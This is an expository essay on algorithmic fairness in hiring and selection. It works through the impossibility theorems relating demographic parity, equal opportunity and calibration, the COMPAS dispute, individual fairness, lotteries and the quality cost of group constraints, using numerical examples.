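The preferences and incentives of the people who hire can also limit the effect of a fairer list. In 2021, Tom Sühr, Sophie Hilgard and Himabindu Lakkaraju tested this with 1,079 participants in a simulation of online hiring, using data from TaskRabbit, a site for freelance odd jobs. According to Parasurama and Ipeirotis's summary, fair ranking improved the outcomes of under-represented candidates in some jobs but helped less in jobs where gender preferences persisted, such as moving assistance. In a similar study from 2019, Andi Peng and colleagues changed the gender balance of the candidates they showed to participants. A better balance corrected for bias in some jobs but had no effect in strongly gendered ones, such as nanny and urologist.

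In 2016 Facebook began to give recruiters one point for each successful candidate and an extra point if that person added to the company's diversity. The managers who made the final decision got no such reward and turned down many of the candidates. Former recruiters said many of their colleagues gave up and went back to their usual methods.

These findings make it harder to judge why a fair ranking has no effect on hiring. If women make up half of the shortlist but few of the hires, the manager may prefer men, or may be applying the same standard as the algorithm. The employer can compare how often the manager chooses women and men with similar screening scores. If the rates are similar, the shared standard is the more likely explanation, although that standard may itself be unfair.

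Recruiters can also make a list fairer. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that Jobindex's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an algorithm recommended candidates, and the recruiter could check these recommendations or go straight to a manual search of more than 180,000 CVs with names, photographs and gender hidden. The researchers compared how often qualified women and qualified men appeared in the results. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the algorithm, and recruiters who first checked the recommendations and then searched for more people produced the fairest lists.

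The recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the recommendations, often according to its industry and how hard it seemed to fill. Some of the difference may therefore come from the jobs rather than from the use of recommendations. The study also does not show whether fairer lists lead to fairer hiring, because Jobindex does not know which of the people it contacts get the job.

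## Why the group criteria cannot all hold at once

An employer that wants a fair list might try to satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity together. The equation that links the four rates in any group shows what this would cost. Rearranged, it reads

precision = true positive rate × base rate ÷ selection rate.

A group's precision equals its true positive rate times its base rate, divided by its selection rate. Demographic parity makes the selection rate the same in both groups, and equal opportunity makes the true positive rate the same, so precision must be proportional to the base rate. In the running example, the base rates are 50% in A and 25% in B, so any list that meets both criteria has twice the precision in A as in B, unless it contains no qualified people.

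### Three lists for 20 places

The employer can equalise any two of the three rates, but not all three:

| | Equal selection rates and precision | Equal true positive rates and precision | Equal selection rates and true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places (A, B) | 12, 8 | 15, 5 | 12, 8 |
| Qualified people selected (A, B) | 12, 8 | 15, 5 | 12, 4 |
| Selection rate (A, B) | 20%, 20% | 25%, 12.5% | 20%, 20% |
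| True positive rate (A, B) | 40%, 80% | 50%, 50% | 40%, 40% |
| Precision (A, B) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 50% |

With parity and only qualified hires, a qualified applicant from B is twice as likely to get a job as one from A. The employer cannot fix this by hiring more qualified people from A, because all 12 of A's places already go to qualified people. It can only lower B's true positive rate to 40%, by replacing four of B's qualified hires with unqualified applicants from B, so that six of B's 10 qualified applicants miss out. Nobody in A benefits, and the employer has four workers who cannot do the job.

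If both criteria hold, at least a fifth of the people selected are unqualified, however few places there are. A gets 60% of the places, all of which can go to qualified people, but at most half of B's 40% can.

Bargh and colleagues give a larger example, in which a bank picks mortgage applications for a full review. Of 6,000 experienced workers who apply, 2,000 would repay on time, compared with 200 of 2,000 young workers. The bank picks 30% of each group, including 70% of the people in each group who would repay, so it meets both demographic parity and equal opportunity. But 78% of the experienced workers it picks would repay, and only 23% of the young ones. A bank that checks every file before lending may accept this difference, but an employer that hires everyone on its list has no second check.

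Equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, makes the conflict with parity worse. A group's selection rate is

base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

If all the rates except the base rate are equal across groups, subtracting B's equation from A's leaves

(A's base rate − B's base rate) × (true positive rate − false positive rate) = 0.

So either the base rates are equal, or a qualified person has no better chance of selection than an unqualified one. In the running example, selection in the second case would be no better than a lottery, which would give eight of the 20 places to qualified people on average.

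### The impossibility theorems

The best-known results of this kind came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending in both groups, and the data supported both claims.

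Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed why the two sides could not both be satisfied. Their theorem concerns scores that state a probability, such as an applicant's chance of being qualified, and it covers three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% are qualified, and so on for every score.
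- **Balance for the positive class:** qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people, which the balance conditions make the same in both groups. For the running example this gives

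A: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

B: 0.75x + 0.25y = 0.25

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every qualified person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many other solutions. The proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores. Raghavan, who co-wrote the proof, points out in a later survey, *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (2024), that the result applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

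Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions, with equal precision in place of calibration. It rests on another equation that holds in every group:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate.

If two groups have different base rates but equal precision and equal true positive rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the employer hires 15 people from A and 5 from B, and 80% of the hires from each group are qualified. The employer has then hired 12 qualified people from A and 4 from B, so both true positive rates are 40%. But it has also hired 3 of A's 30 unqualified applicants and only 1 of B's 30. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive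 rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

Chouldechova's equation also allows an exception: equalized odds and equal precision can both hold despite unequal base rates when everyone selected is qualified. The list with 15 qualified people from A and 5 from B satisfies both. A selector with few places and a good score can therefore avoid this conflict, but not the one between demographic parity and equal opportunity.

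Neither theorem is mainly about parity. Chouldechova sets it aside as hard to justify for predicting crime, but calls it well suited to employment and admissions. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when base rates differ, equal average scores conflict with calibration, which ties each group's average to its base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) covers three families of criteria: equal scores overall, equal scores among people with the same outcome, and scores that mean the same in each group. When base rates differ, no two of these can hold together unless the score is perfect or useless.

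The list of 12 qualified people from A and 8 from B has equal selection rates and equal precision, but it is not a counterexample, because the share of qualified people must also be equal among those rejected. The employer rejects 48 people from A, of whom 18 (38%) are qualified, and 32 from B, of whom 2 (6%) are qualified.

### One cut-off for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the theorems show conflicts between several flawed criteria and are weak evidence about whether a fair decision is possible. They would estimate each person's probability of the outcome as accurately as possible, using group membership if it improves the estimate, and then apply the same cut-off to everyone.

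This rule generally breaks both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Suppose the employer cannot identify qualified applicants with certainty but has accurate probabilities:

| Chance of being qualified | Applicants from A | Applicants from B |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 36 | 14 |
| 0% | 8 | 22 |

The base rates are still 50% in group A and 25% in group B. The employer hires the 20 people with a 75% chance, so everyone faces the same standard. But the selection rates are 26.7% for A and 10% for B, and the expected true positive rates are 40% and 30%. To reach demographic parity, the employer would have to pass over four people from A with a 75% chance and hire four from B with a 50% chance.

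Even when a selector applies the same standard to everyone, selection rates and true positive rates can differ between groups if the groups' probabilities are spread differently. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A biased selector applies different standards to different groups, and the difference appears at the margin, among people who only just get in or miss out. Selection rates and true positive rates also depend on people far from the cut-off.

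Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalising error rates can hurt everyone. They take violent-crime risk estimates for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and suppose that courts should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. Equal false positive rates would require cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these figures the wrong way round, as its next sentences show.) Courts would then detain white defendants who pose little risk and release Black defendants who pose more, and the harm would often fall on the released defendants' own neighbours.

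Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute Hardt and colleagues' claim that equalising error rates encourages selectors to gather better information. In the Broward data, the risk estimates distinguished reoffenders from non-reoffenders about equally well in both groups, but the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They could equalise the rates by deliberately making the estimates for Black defendants less accurate, to the point where those estimates were barely better than chance.

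The argument that everyone loses is much weaker for jobs and school places. A court can detain any number of people, but when an employer with 20 places moves one from group A to group B, someone in B gains the place that someone in A loses. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves list scarce resources and wider benefits, such as those of a diverse student body, among the reasons for departing from a single cut-off.

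A single cut-off can also be unfair when the estimates behind it leave out relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. Its estimates can be accurate on average for both Black and white applicants, yet the bank can still deny loans to creditworthy Black applicants in poorer areas. Rastogi and Joachims's example has the same problem, with a college that estimates every minority applicant's chance at 10% and admits none of them.

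### Settling for approximate equality

Exact equality may not be necessary. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that their three conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but this leaves open how near is near enough. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined this question for Chouldechova's three rates: precision, false positive rate and false negative rate (the share of qualified people rejected). When they allowed each rate to differ between groups by up to five percentage points, they found many workable combinations if base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

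They then searched five real datasets for lists that met all three conditions, with 30% of each list made up of errors. Some of the results were:

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | List sizes that work, as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exam in Ukraine, women and men | 30.9%, 31.3% | All |
| Mathematics exam in Ukraine, rural and urban | 39.9%, 28.1% | 5–90% |
| Ukrainian-language exam, women and men | 4.3%, 10.7% | None |
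| Diabetes risk in Bangladesh, women and men | 90.1%, 44.8% | 5–10% |

On the language exam, the base rates are only 6.4 percentage points apart, but one is two and a half times the other. The equations depend on ratios, so a gap in points can be misleading.

These results have two limitations for a selector. Bell and colleagues' program used everyone's outcome to search for a list, so it showed that suitable lists exist, but not that anyone could find them in advance. Very short lists can also pass too easily, because when a selector takes only a small share of the qualified people in every group, those shares cannot be many percentage points apart.

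The identity shows how much a tolerance can achieve for demographic parity and equal opportunity. Suppose the employer accepts a list if the lower group's rate is at least four-fifths of the higher group's on selection rate, true positive rate and precision. A list can meet this standard only if the groups' base rates differ by a factor of at most 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.95. The factor in the running example is 2, slightly above that limit, so no list can meet even this generous standard. If the employer instead limits the gaps in selection rates and true positive rates to five percentage points and lets precision vary, it can hire 13 people from A, all qualified, and 7 from B, 4 of them qualified. This gives 17 qualified hires, one more than under exact equality.

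### Changing the label or the data

The conflict disappears if the true base rates are equal. In the earlier case, biased ratings recorded only 10 of B's 20 qualified applicants, but the true base rate is 50% in both groups. A list with 12 qualified people from A and 8 from B therefore has a selection rate of 20%, a true positive rate of 40% and precision of 100% in each group. Blum and Stangl, cited by Raghavan, found that fairness constraints can even make decisions more accurate under some assumptions about how bias enters the data.

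A new label works only if it is closer to the truth. Adjusting the records until the base rates match does not change who can do the job. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues that resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. The result seemed to reach parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers checked it against data from audit studies.

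When base rates differ, removing every trace of group membership from the data also removes all information about who is qualified. Smola and Smola prove this for features that carry no information about a person's group, both overall and among people with the same outcome. Removing only some of the group information preserves some predictive power, but the trade-off worsens as the gap in base rates grows.

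### Dropping a criterion

If the base rates really differ, the employer cannot meet all the group criteria at once. Few employers would willingly hire people who cannot do the job, so in practice they usually choose between equal selection rates and equal true positive rates.

Raghavan's survey finds no agreement on which measures should come first. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that, of the three conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, only calibration bears on fairness, because even the best possible predictions can produce unequal error rates. By contrast, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration concerns a selector's beliefs rather than its actions, which are what fairness is about. Others would ask the people affected, or question whether prediction should decide the matter at all.

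Passing difficult cases to a person does not remove the need to choose between the criteria. Raghavan describes systems that decide only some cases, chosen so that base rates are equal across groups, and leave the rest to human reviewers. Such a system can meet every criterion on the cases it decides, but the theorem still applies to the process as a whole.

### Whether the gap is real

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace the choice to beliefs about measurement. They distinguish the qualities a selector cares about from the measurements that stand in for them. A college might value perseverance, for example, but have only the results of a questionnaire. They describe two assumptions about the relationship:

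- **"What you see is what you get":** the measurements are accurate, so a gap in scores between groups reflects a real difference.
- **"We're all equal":** the groups are essentially alike in the qualities that matter, so a gap in scores comes from the measurement.

If scores accurately reflect ability, a selector should treat people with similar scores similarly, and equalising the groups' results would be unfair to people with higher scores. If the groups are equally able and the gap in scores comes from bias, equal results remove that bias, while ranking by score carries it into the decision. Friedler and colleagues show that no method is right under both assumptions. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that the assumptions contradict each other once the measurements show a gap.

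In the running example, an employer that trusts the score completely would keep the original list of 17 applicants from group A and 3 from group B. One that believes the groups are equally qualified would choose 12 and 8. An employer that accepts the record of who is qualified, with base rates of 50% for A and 25% for B, but rejects the score's low ranking of B's qualified applicants would apply equal opportunity and choose 15 and 5.

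Both assumptions may be partly right, since biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference. If B really had 14 qualified applicants, more than the 10 on record but fewer than the 20 that would match A's base rate, equal opportunity would call for about 14 places for A and 6 for B. An employer in this position needs to estimate how much of the recorded gap is real, and there is sometimes evidence to help. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal SAT questions worked differently for African-American students, though this does not show that the groups would score equally on a better test.

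The second assumption can also mean that the groups do differ but the selector should act as if they did not. A college might take this view if it attributes differences in achievement to the quality of neighbourhood schools, which applicants could not control. Another college might want the students who are best prepared when they apply. Better measurement cannot settle this disagreement, because the two colleges may agree on every fact about their applicants.

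## Group constraints and individual merit

If the employer divides its 20 places into 12 for group A and 8 for group B, five applicants from A lose jobs they would have won on score alone. Equal opportunity, with 15 places and 5, costs two applicants from A their jobs. Any of them could make this argument:

1. The score measures merit.
2. Greater merit gives an applicant a claim not to lose a place to someone with less.
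3. The constraint gives the applicant's place to someone with less merit.
4. The constraint therefore wrongs the applicant.

Everyone hired under either division is qualified, so the complaint is about the order of qualified candidates. Zehlike and colleagues give an example in which a college interviews the top four of eight applicants, half of them women. The top five total scores are 14, 12, 11, 10 and 8, and only the third and fifth belong to women. To interview two women and two men, the college replaces the man who scored 10 with the woman who scored 8. They had the same school grades, but she scored one point lower on each of the two parts of the SAT.

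More applicants may feel wronged by a group constraint than lose a place because of it. Suppose B's eighth applicant ranks 35th in the whole pool. Of the 34 people above, 27 come from A, and 15 of those 27 get no job under the 12 and 8 split. All 15 scored higher than someone who was hired, but ten of them would not have been hired without the split either.

### Errors and near-ties

A score is only evidence of merit, and it can mislead. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) give three reasons in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*: a model learns from a limited sample of past cases, features such as grades partly reflect chance, and an applicant's performance in the job is still in the future.

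A gap between two scores is weak evidence of who is better when it is small relative to the measurement error. Suppose one applicant scores 80 and another 78, and that scores vary around a person's true level with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors are normally distributed and the employer knows nothing else, the probability that the first applicant is better is only 64%. With a gap of ten points, it would be 96%.

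The order of candidates can also depend on how the selector weights several measures. In an example from *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, one candidate scores 0.4 and 0.7 on two criteria and another scores 0.7 and 0.35. With equal weights, the first candidate leads by 0.55 to 0.525. If the first criterion counts for 60%, the second candidate leads by 0.56 to 0.52. A selector who thinks the criteria matter about equally has little reason to insist on either order.

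The applicant with 80 points has a 64% chance of having more merit than the person who got the job. That is a good reason for an employer to rank by score, but it makes for a weak personal grievance, because there is a 36% chance that the person hired has more merit. B's applicant cannot appeal to random error either, since the higher scorer is still more likely to have more merit.

This defence works best for swaps close to the cut-off. Equal opportunity replaces A's 16th and 17th applicants with B's fourth and fifth. Demographic parity also replaces A's 13th, 14th and 15th with B's sixth, seventh and eighth, and the score gaps in these additional swaps are larger and harder to dismiss as error.

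### Desert and the purpose of a place

Even if a score measures merit accurately, the idea that merit gives anyone a claim to a place still needs a justification. One justification is desert, the view that people earn places through talent and effort, and that a selector who passes over a more deserving person withholds something owed to them.

Allan Bakke was a white applicant to a California medical school that reserved 16 of its 100 places for disadvantaged minority students. In his 1977 essay *Why Bakke Has No Case*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that no set of abilities counts as merit in the abstract. Quick hands are a merit in a surgeon only because they help patients, and if a doctor's race also helped the school to serve the public, it would count for the same reason. On this view, places exist to serve an institution's purposes and are not prizes for past achievement.

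One objection is that an employer could then turn away everyone from group B because its customers dislike them. Dworkin answered that nobody should lose a place because others hold their group in contempt, and that Bakke had not lost his for that reason.

Another objection is based on expectations. New York City tells families that its specialized high schools admit students in order of test score, and children prepare accordingly. A student whose score earned a seat would have a strong complaint if the city changed the rule afterwards. But that complaint is based on the city's promise, not on merit, so it gives no one a right to the same rule next year.

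Dworkin's view gives more support to a medical school with several purposes than to an employer that only wants the work done well. Such an employer has its own reason to hire the best applicants. If it hires weaker ones, it fails by its own standard, but that does not mean it has wronged the applicants it rejected.

Scores also reflect luck, which is a further difficulty for the desert view. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) describes luck egalitarianism, a family of theories according to which inequalities are just only if they do not result from brute luck. Having parents who could pay for test tuition is luck in this sense. Binns also gives the example of two people with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language and may therefore be more able or have worked harder.

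The merit argument may conflate two senses of "merit", expected performance and a personal claim to the job. A good score can measure expected performance, but Dworkin denies that expected performance gives anyone such a claim. Effort in difficult circumstances is a better basis for one, but most scores measure it badly.

### Correcting a mistaken order

The third step of the argument fails if the score put the candidates in the wrong order. Suppose good evidence shows that a test understates the scores of everyone in B by five points. A's 16th and 17th applicants scored 81 and 80, and B's fourth and fifth scored 78 and 77, which become 83 and 82 after correction. An employer that hires B's two applicants instead of A's passes over nobody with greater merit. There are proofs that representation constraints can improve a selection when scores are biased in this way.

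But the correction has to match the error. If the test understates only applicants from certain schools, giving five points to everyone in B raises some scores too much. A representation constraint is cruder still because it fixes the number of places before anyone has seen the scores, so it might give B eight places when the correction justifies only five. If the test is accurate and A's applicants are stronger, the constraint passes over people with more merit, and its defenders need a reason other than correction.

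*Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* proposes changing the scoring formula for everyone. This avoids the appearance of passing anyone over, because no rejected applicant scores higher under the new formula than someone who got in. But an applicant who would have been admitted under the old weights can still object that the college chose the new ones for their effect on groups. The objection is weak when the two sets of weights are equally defensible, and stronger when the college has to abandon weights it had good reason to use.

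### Individual fairness

The passed-over applicant might appeal instead to the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues made this principle into a formal condition, individual fairness. It requires a distance d(x, y) that states how different two people are for the task at hand, which here runs from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are entirely different. A selection procedure M, which gives each person a probability of each outcome, is individually fair if

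D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y,

where D measures how much their probabilities differ. When the only outcomes are selection and rejection, the simplest version is

|P(x selected) − P(y selected)| ≤ d(x, y).

If two applicants are at a distance of 0.1, their chances of a job may differ by at most ten percentage points.

Ranking by score usually breaks this condition. The 20th applicant is certain of a place and the 21st has no chance, even if they are almost identical. An applicant who lost a place to a group constraint therefore cannot use individual fairness to defend the original list.

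A lottery can meet the condition. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes one in which a candidate's chance of selection rises linearly with estimated quality until it reaches 100%. If the employer's 100 applicants had evenly spaced scores, the first ten could be certain of a place, and the chances of the next 20 could fall in equal steps from 97.5% to 2.5%. The 20th and 21st applicants would have chances of 52.5% and 47.5%.

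What individual fairness requires depends on how the distance between applicants is defined. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation propose a distance publicly and keep refining it, and they admit that obtaining one is among the hardest parts of their approach. If an employer sets the distance to 0 between any two qualified applicants and 1 between a qualified and an unqualified applicant, individual fairness requires that every qualified applicant have the same chance of selection, and so implies equal opportunity.

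Individual fairness does not imply demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues prove that the gap in selection rates can be as large as the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the least average distance that members of one group would have to move to match the other. In the running example, a quarter of B's members would have to move from unqualified to qualified, a distance of 1, so an individually fair procedure could have a gap of up to 25 percentage points.

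Such gaps make abuse possible. In another example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of the majority. A lender that showed a hostile advertisement to everyone with a low score would treat similar people alike, but it would drive away nine-tenths of the minority and only a tenth of the majority.

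### When a worse candidate comes first

Individual fairness is also different from the rule that a better candidate must never rank below a worse one. The original list of 20 follows that rule, at least by score, but is not individually fair. The reverse is possible too, as Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows with a "folding map". The map reverses the scores within a chosen range and lowers the scores above it. For the range from 60 to 70, it gives results like these:

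| Applicant | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 60 |
| Second | 75 | 55 |
| Third | 68 | 52 |
| Fourth | 62 | 58 |
| Fifth | 59 | 59 |

No two people's scores are further apart than before, so if the original scores were individually fair, the new ones are too. But the applicant who had 62 now ranks above those who had 68 and 75. A selector could choose a range that contains many people from one group and rank the weaker ones first. This is the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues raised as an objection to demographic parity.

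Räz also shows that a careless choice of distance can make individual fairness trivial. If a selector records enough detail to tell everyone apart and treats any two different people as entirely dissimilar, every possible selection is individually fair. He considers also requiring that selection preserve the order of merit. This would rule out the folding map, but it would also rule out every group constraint that moves a less able person ahead of an abler one. The passed-over applicant is really relying on this rule about order, which depends on the measure of merit as heavily as individual fairness depends on the distance.

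### Binns on the source of the conflict

Binns argues that group fairness and individual fairness do not conflict in principle. The conflict, in his view, is between beliefs about why groups have different scores, and each belief can lead to a measure of either kind:

| Belief about the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from personal choices | Compare people by raw score | Require predictions to be equally well calibrated in each group |
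| It comes from unjust structures | Adjust scores for group disadvantage, then compare | Require demographic parity |

In Binns's main example, a college concludes that adversity lowers a disadvantaged group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. It can then treat an applicant from that group with 1500 points as similar to another applicant with 1600. Someone with 1550 who loses a place to the first applicant has no complaint about consistency unless they dispute the adjustment. Binns accepts that comparing raw scores conflicts with demographic parity, but says these two measures rest on opposite beliefs. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) also describes the two kinds of fairness as complementary.

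He adds that individual fairness is less individual than its name suggests, because it treats everyone with the same recorded features as interchangeable. Räz disagrees because a selector could record enough features to make each person unique. But on Räz's own account, the condition may then forbid nothing, so this reply does little to restore individual fairness as a distinct principle.

A better answer to Binns starts from the fact that a gap between groups can be both unjust and real. Adversity may lower test scores without affecting ability, in which case adding 100 points corrects a mistake. But poor schooling may also leave students less prepared, in which case their scores accurately reflect their preparation. Binns's example covers both cases, because he supposes that discrimination affects graduation rates as well as scores. In the second case, a college that treats 1500 as equal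 to 1600 is making up for injustice to the disadvantage of a better-prepared applicant. That may be right, but the college still owes that applicant a justification, even if redefining "similar" means the formula no longer counts their treatment as unfair.

The adjustment is also based on a group average, so it gives 100 points to a privileged member of the disadvantaged group and none to a poor applicant from the other group.

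Once evidence about the task has fixed the distance between applicants, arithmetic shows the conflict between individual fairness and demographic parity. Suppose again that all qualified applicants are alike and all unqualified applicants are alike. Individual fairness then requires equalized odds, which the employer can combine with demographic parity only by holding a lottery among all 100 applicants. The list with 12 qualified people from A and 8 from B avoids the lottery, but it gives qualified applicants from B an 80% chance and those from A a 40% chance. Dwork and colleagues reach the same conclusion for groups that differ greatly, so their procedure for keeping parity relaxes the individual fairness condition between groups. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* finds that the conflict arises even without random error, although accepting some difference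 between the groups can sometimes resolve it.

Binns is therefore right that the labels "individual" and "group" do not explain the disagreement, and that an employer should first ask what caused the gap. An employer that knows the cause may still have to choose which applicants to disappoint.

### High scorers skipped within their own group

Constraints can also harm people in the groups they are meant to help. With only two groups, the employer can take the highest scorers from each, and nobody loses to a weaker member of their own group. That is no longer guaranteed when constraints cover several traits, such as race and gender. Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, illustrate the problem with 12 candidates for a committee of four:

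| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99, 98 | 96, 95 |
| Black | 91, 91 | 90, 89 |
| Asian | 87, 87 | 86, 83 |

The committee must have two men, two women and at least one person of each race. The highest possible total score is 373, achieved by selecting the white men who scored 99 and 98, the Black woman who scored 90 and the Asian woman who scored 86. This selection skips the two highest-scoring women, the two highest-scoring Black candidates and the two highest-scoring Asian candidates, but no white men.

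This happens because a Black or Asian woman satisfies two constraints with one place, freeing another for a high-scoring white man. Low-scoring groups suffer most because the selector chooses their members for their combination of traits.

Another committee has the scores 99, 96, 91 and 86. It includes the best man, woman, white candidate and Black candidate, and its total is 372, only one point lower. But it leaves out the white man with 98, so it is unfair to him instead.

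Yang and colleagues measure unfairness within a group by dividing the lowest score the selector accepted from the group by the highest score it rejected. A value of 1 or more means that no rejected member scored higher than an accepted one. For women, the value is 86/96, or 0.90, on the first committee and 86/95, or 0.91, on the second. For men, it falls from above 1 on the first committee to 91/98, or 0.93, on the second.

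This ratio does not reflect how many people the selector skipped, so a second measure adds up scores. For each person selected from a group, it takes the group's members who scored at least as high as that person and divides the total score of those selected by the total for all of them. The lowest result is the group's value. For women, this measure rises from 0.32 to 0.40.

Yang and colleagues then ranked 5,110 people from a US medical survey by their number of medical visits, with constraints on eight racial groups and two age groups. For some groups, both measures fell below 0.1. The constraints had already lowered the total score by 28% to 34% of the best possible total. Raising the worst-off group's value as far as possible, then the next, lowered it by another 1% to 7%. Medical visits do not measure merit, and the loss in a hiring pool could be quite different. But the mechanism depends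 only on overlapping traits and unequal scores, which hiring pools often have.

### How far a candidate can fall

Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020), in *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*, measure the harm to individuals by how far a constraint pushes them down. A ranking has underranking γ if

new position ≤ γ × original position

for every candidate. If the worst-affected person drops from tenth to 15th, γ is 1.5.

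Some of this harm is unavoidable. Suppose A's applicants fill the top of the original ranking, and B must have at least 40% of every stretch of the new one. A then gets at most 60% of the positions, so its 60th applicant falls from 60th place to 100th or lower, and γ is at least 100/60, or about 1.67. Gorantla and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for any number of groups.

They also offer an algorithm that comes close to the limit. It first spaces the candidates out so that nobody falls further than allowed, then fills the gaps with people who satisfy the group limits. On German credit data and COMPAS scores, it gave the protected group about the same representation as the exact method of Celis and colleagues, with less underranking. In one comparison, the older method pushed some individuals down much further, yet the two methods scored almost equally on the usual measure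 of ranking quality, which is an average and can hide a serious loss to one person.

Underranking suits a list that people read from the top better than a fixed number of jobs. If an employer has 20 places, a candidate who drops from 20th to 30th loses the job, but the γ for that drop is only 1.5, compared with 2 for a drop from first to second. A γ of 1.67 would protect only the original top 12. Gorantla and colleagues acknowledge that the "true" ranking they start from may be debatable or unavailable. If the original order was biased, a candidate's fall in the list may correct that bias.

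### Lotteries for uncertain merit

Singh and colleagues approach merit without using groups. They think it would be highly unfair always to rank an applicant with a grade average of 3.9 above one with 3.8, because the evidence that the first is better is so weak. Their rule ties each person's chance of a high position to the probability that they deserve it:

P(x placed in the first i) ≥ φ × P(x among the best i in merit), for every candidate x and every i.

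The number φ (phi) runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the selector has no constraint, and at 1 the chances must match the evidence exactly. One way to match it exactly is to draw a possible merit for each candidate from the range the evidence supports, then rank everyone by these draws.

Suppose two people apply for one job and the first has a 60% probability of being the better one. The employer can then do no better than this:

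| φ | First applicant's chance | Second applicant's chance | Probability that the better one gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |

Unlike individual fairness, this rule depends only on the order of merit, not on how much merit differs. If the employer were certain that one applicant was very slightly better, full fairness (φ = 1) would always put that applicant first, whereas Dwork and colleagues' condition would require nearly equal chances for both.

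Singh and colleagues tested their method on film recommendations and on a system that suggested papers to people attending a 2020 conference. In both, high levels of fairness made the recommendations only slightly less useful to users. The loss could be larger when selecting people. In the college example from Rastogi and Joachims, many majority applicants have a 90% chance of being qualified, while every minority applicant has a 10% chance. If qualified applicants are equally good, the full rule would give minority applicants about 84 of the 500 places, the same number as equal opportunity, without using group membership to choose. But only about 350 of those admitted would be qualified, compared with 450 if the college admitted the applicants most likely to be qualified. Better evidence about the minority applicants would help both them and the college more than a lottery does.

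A lottery gives applicants a chance in proportion to the evidence of their merit, but rejected applicants can still complain that they may have lost to someone weaker through luck. Rastogi and Joachims note that philosophers disagree about when lotteries are acceptable. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), which designs a lottery for peer review and research grants, suggests that applicants might submit riskier proposals if they knew that chance played a part, and that reviewers might find new ways to influence the result.

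A lottery also does not remove bias from the evidence. If a test scores everyone in B five points too low and the employer does not know it, B's applicants get too small a chance in a lottery, just as they get too low a rank in a fixed ranking. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) combines lotteries with group limits by drawing a ranking at random from those that satisfy the limits. An employer could use such a method to guarantee B a certain number of places and decide near-ties within each group at random.

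## What the constraints cost in the quality of selection

Moving places between groups can also change the quality of the people selected, though it cannot raise that quality if the score is accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) point out in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* that a committee that could measure every applicant exactly would sort them and take the top k. Any other list replaces someone above the cut-off with someone below it, so its total quality cannot be higher.

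Suppose ten people apply for five places, and their scores measure their quality exactly. The six from group A score 92, 88, 85, 81, 74 and 70, and the four from group B score 79, 76, 72 and 60.

| Minimum places for B | Selected from A | Selected from B | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 92, 88, 85, 81 | 79 | 425 | 0 |
| 2 | 92, 88, 85 | 79, 76 | 420 | 5 |
| 3 | 92, 88 | 79, 76, 72 | 407 | 18 |
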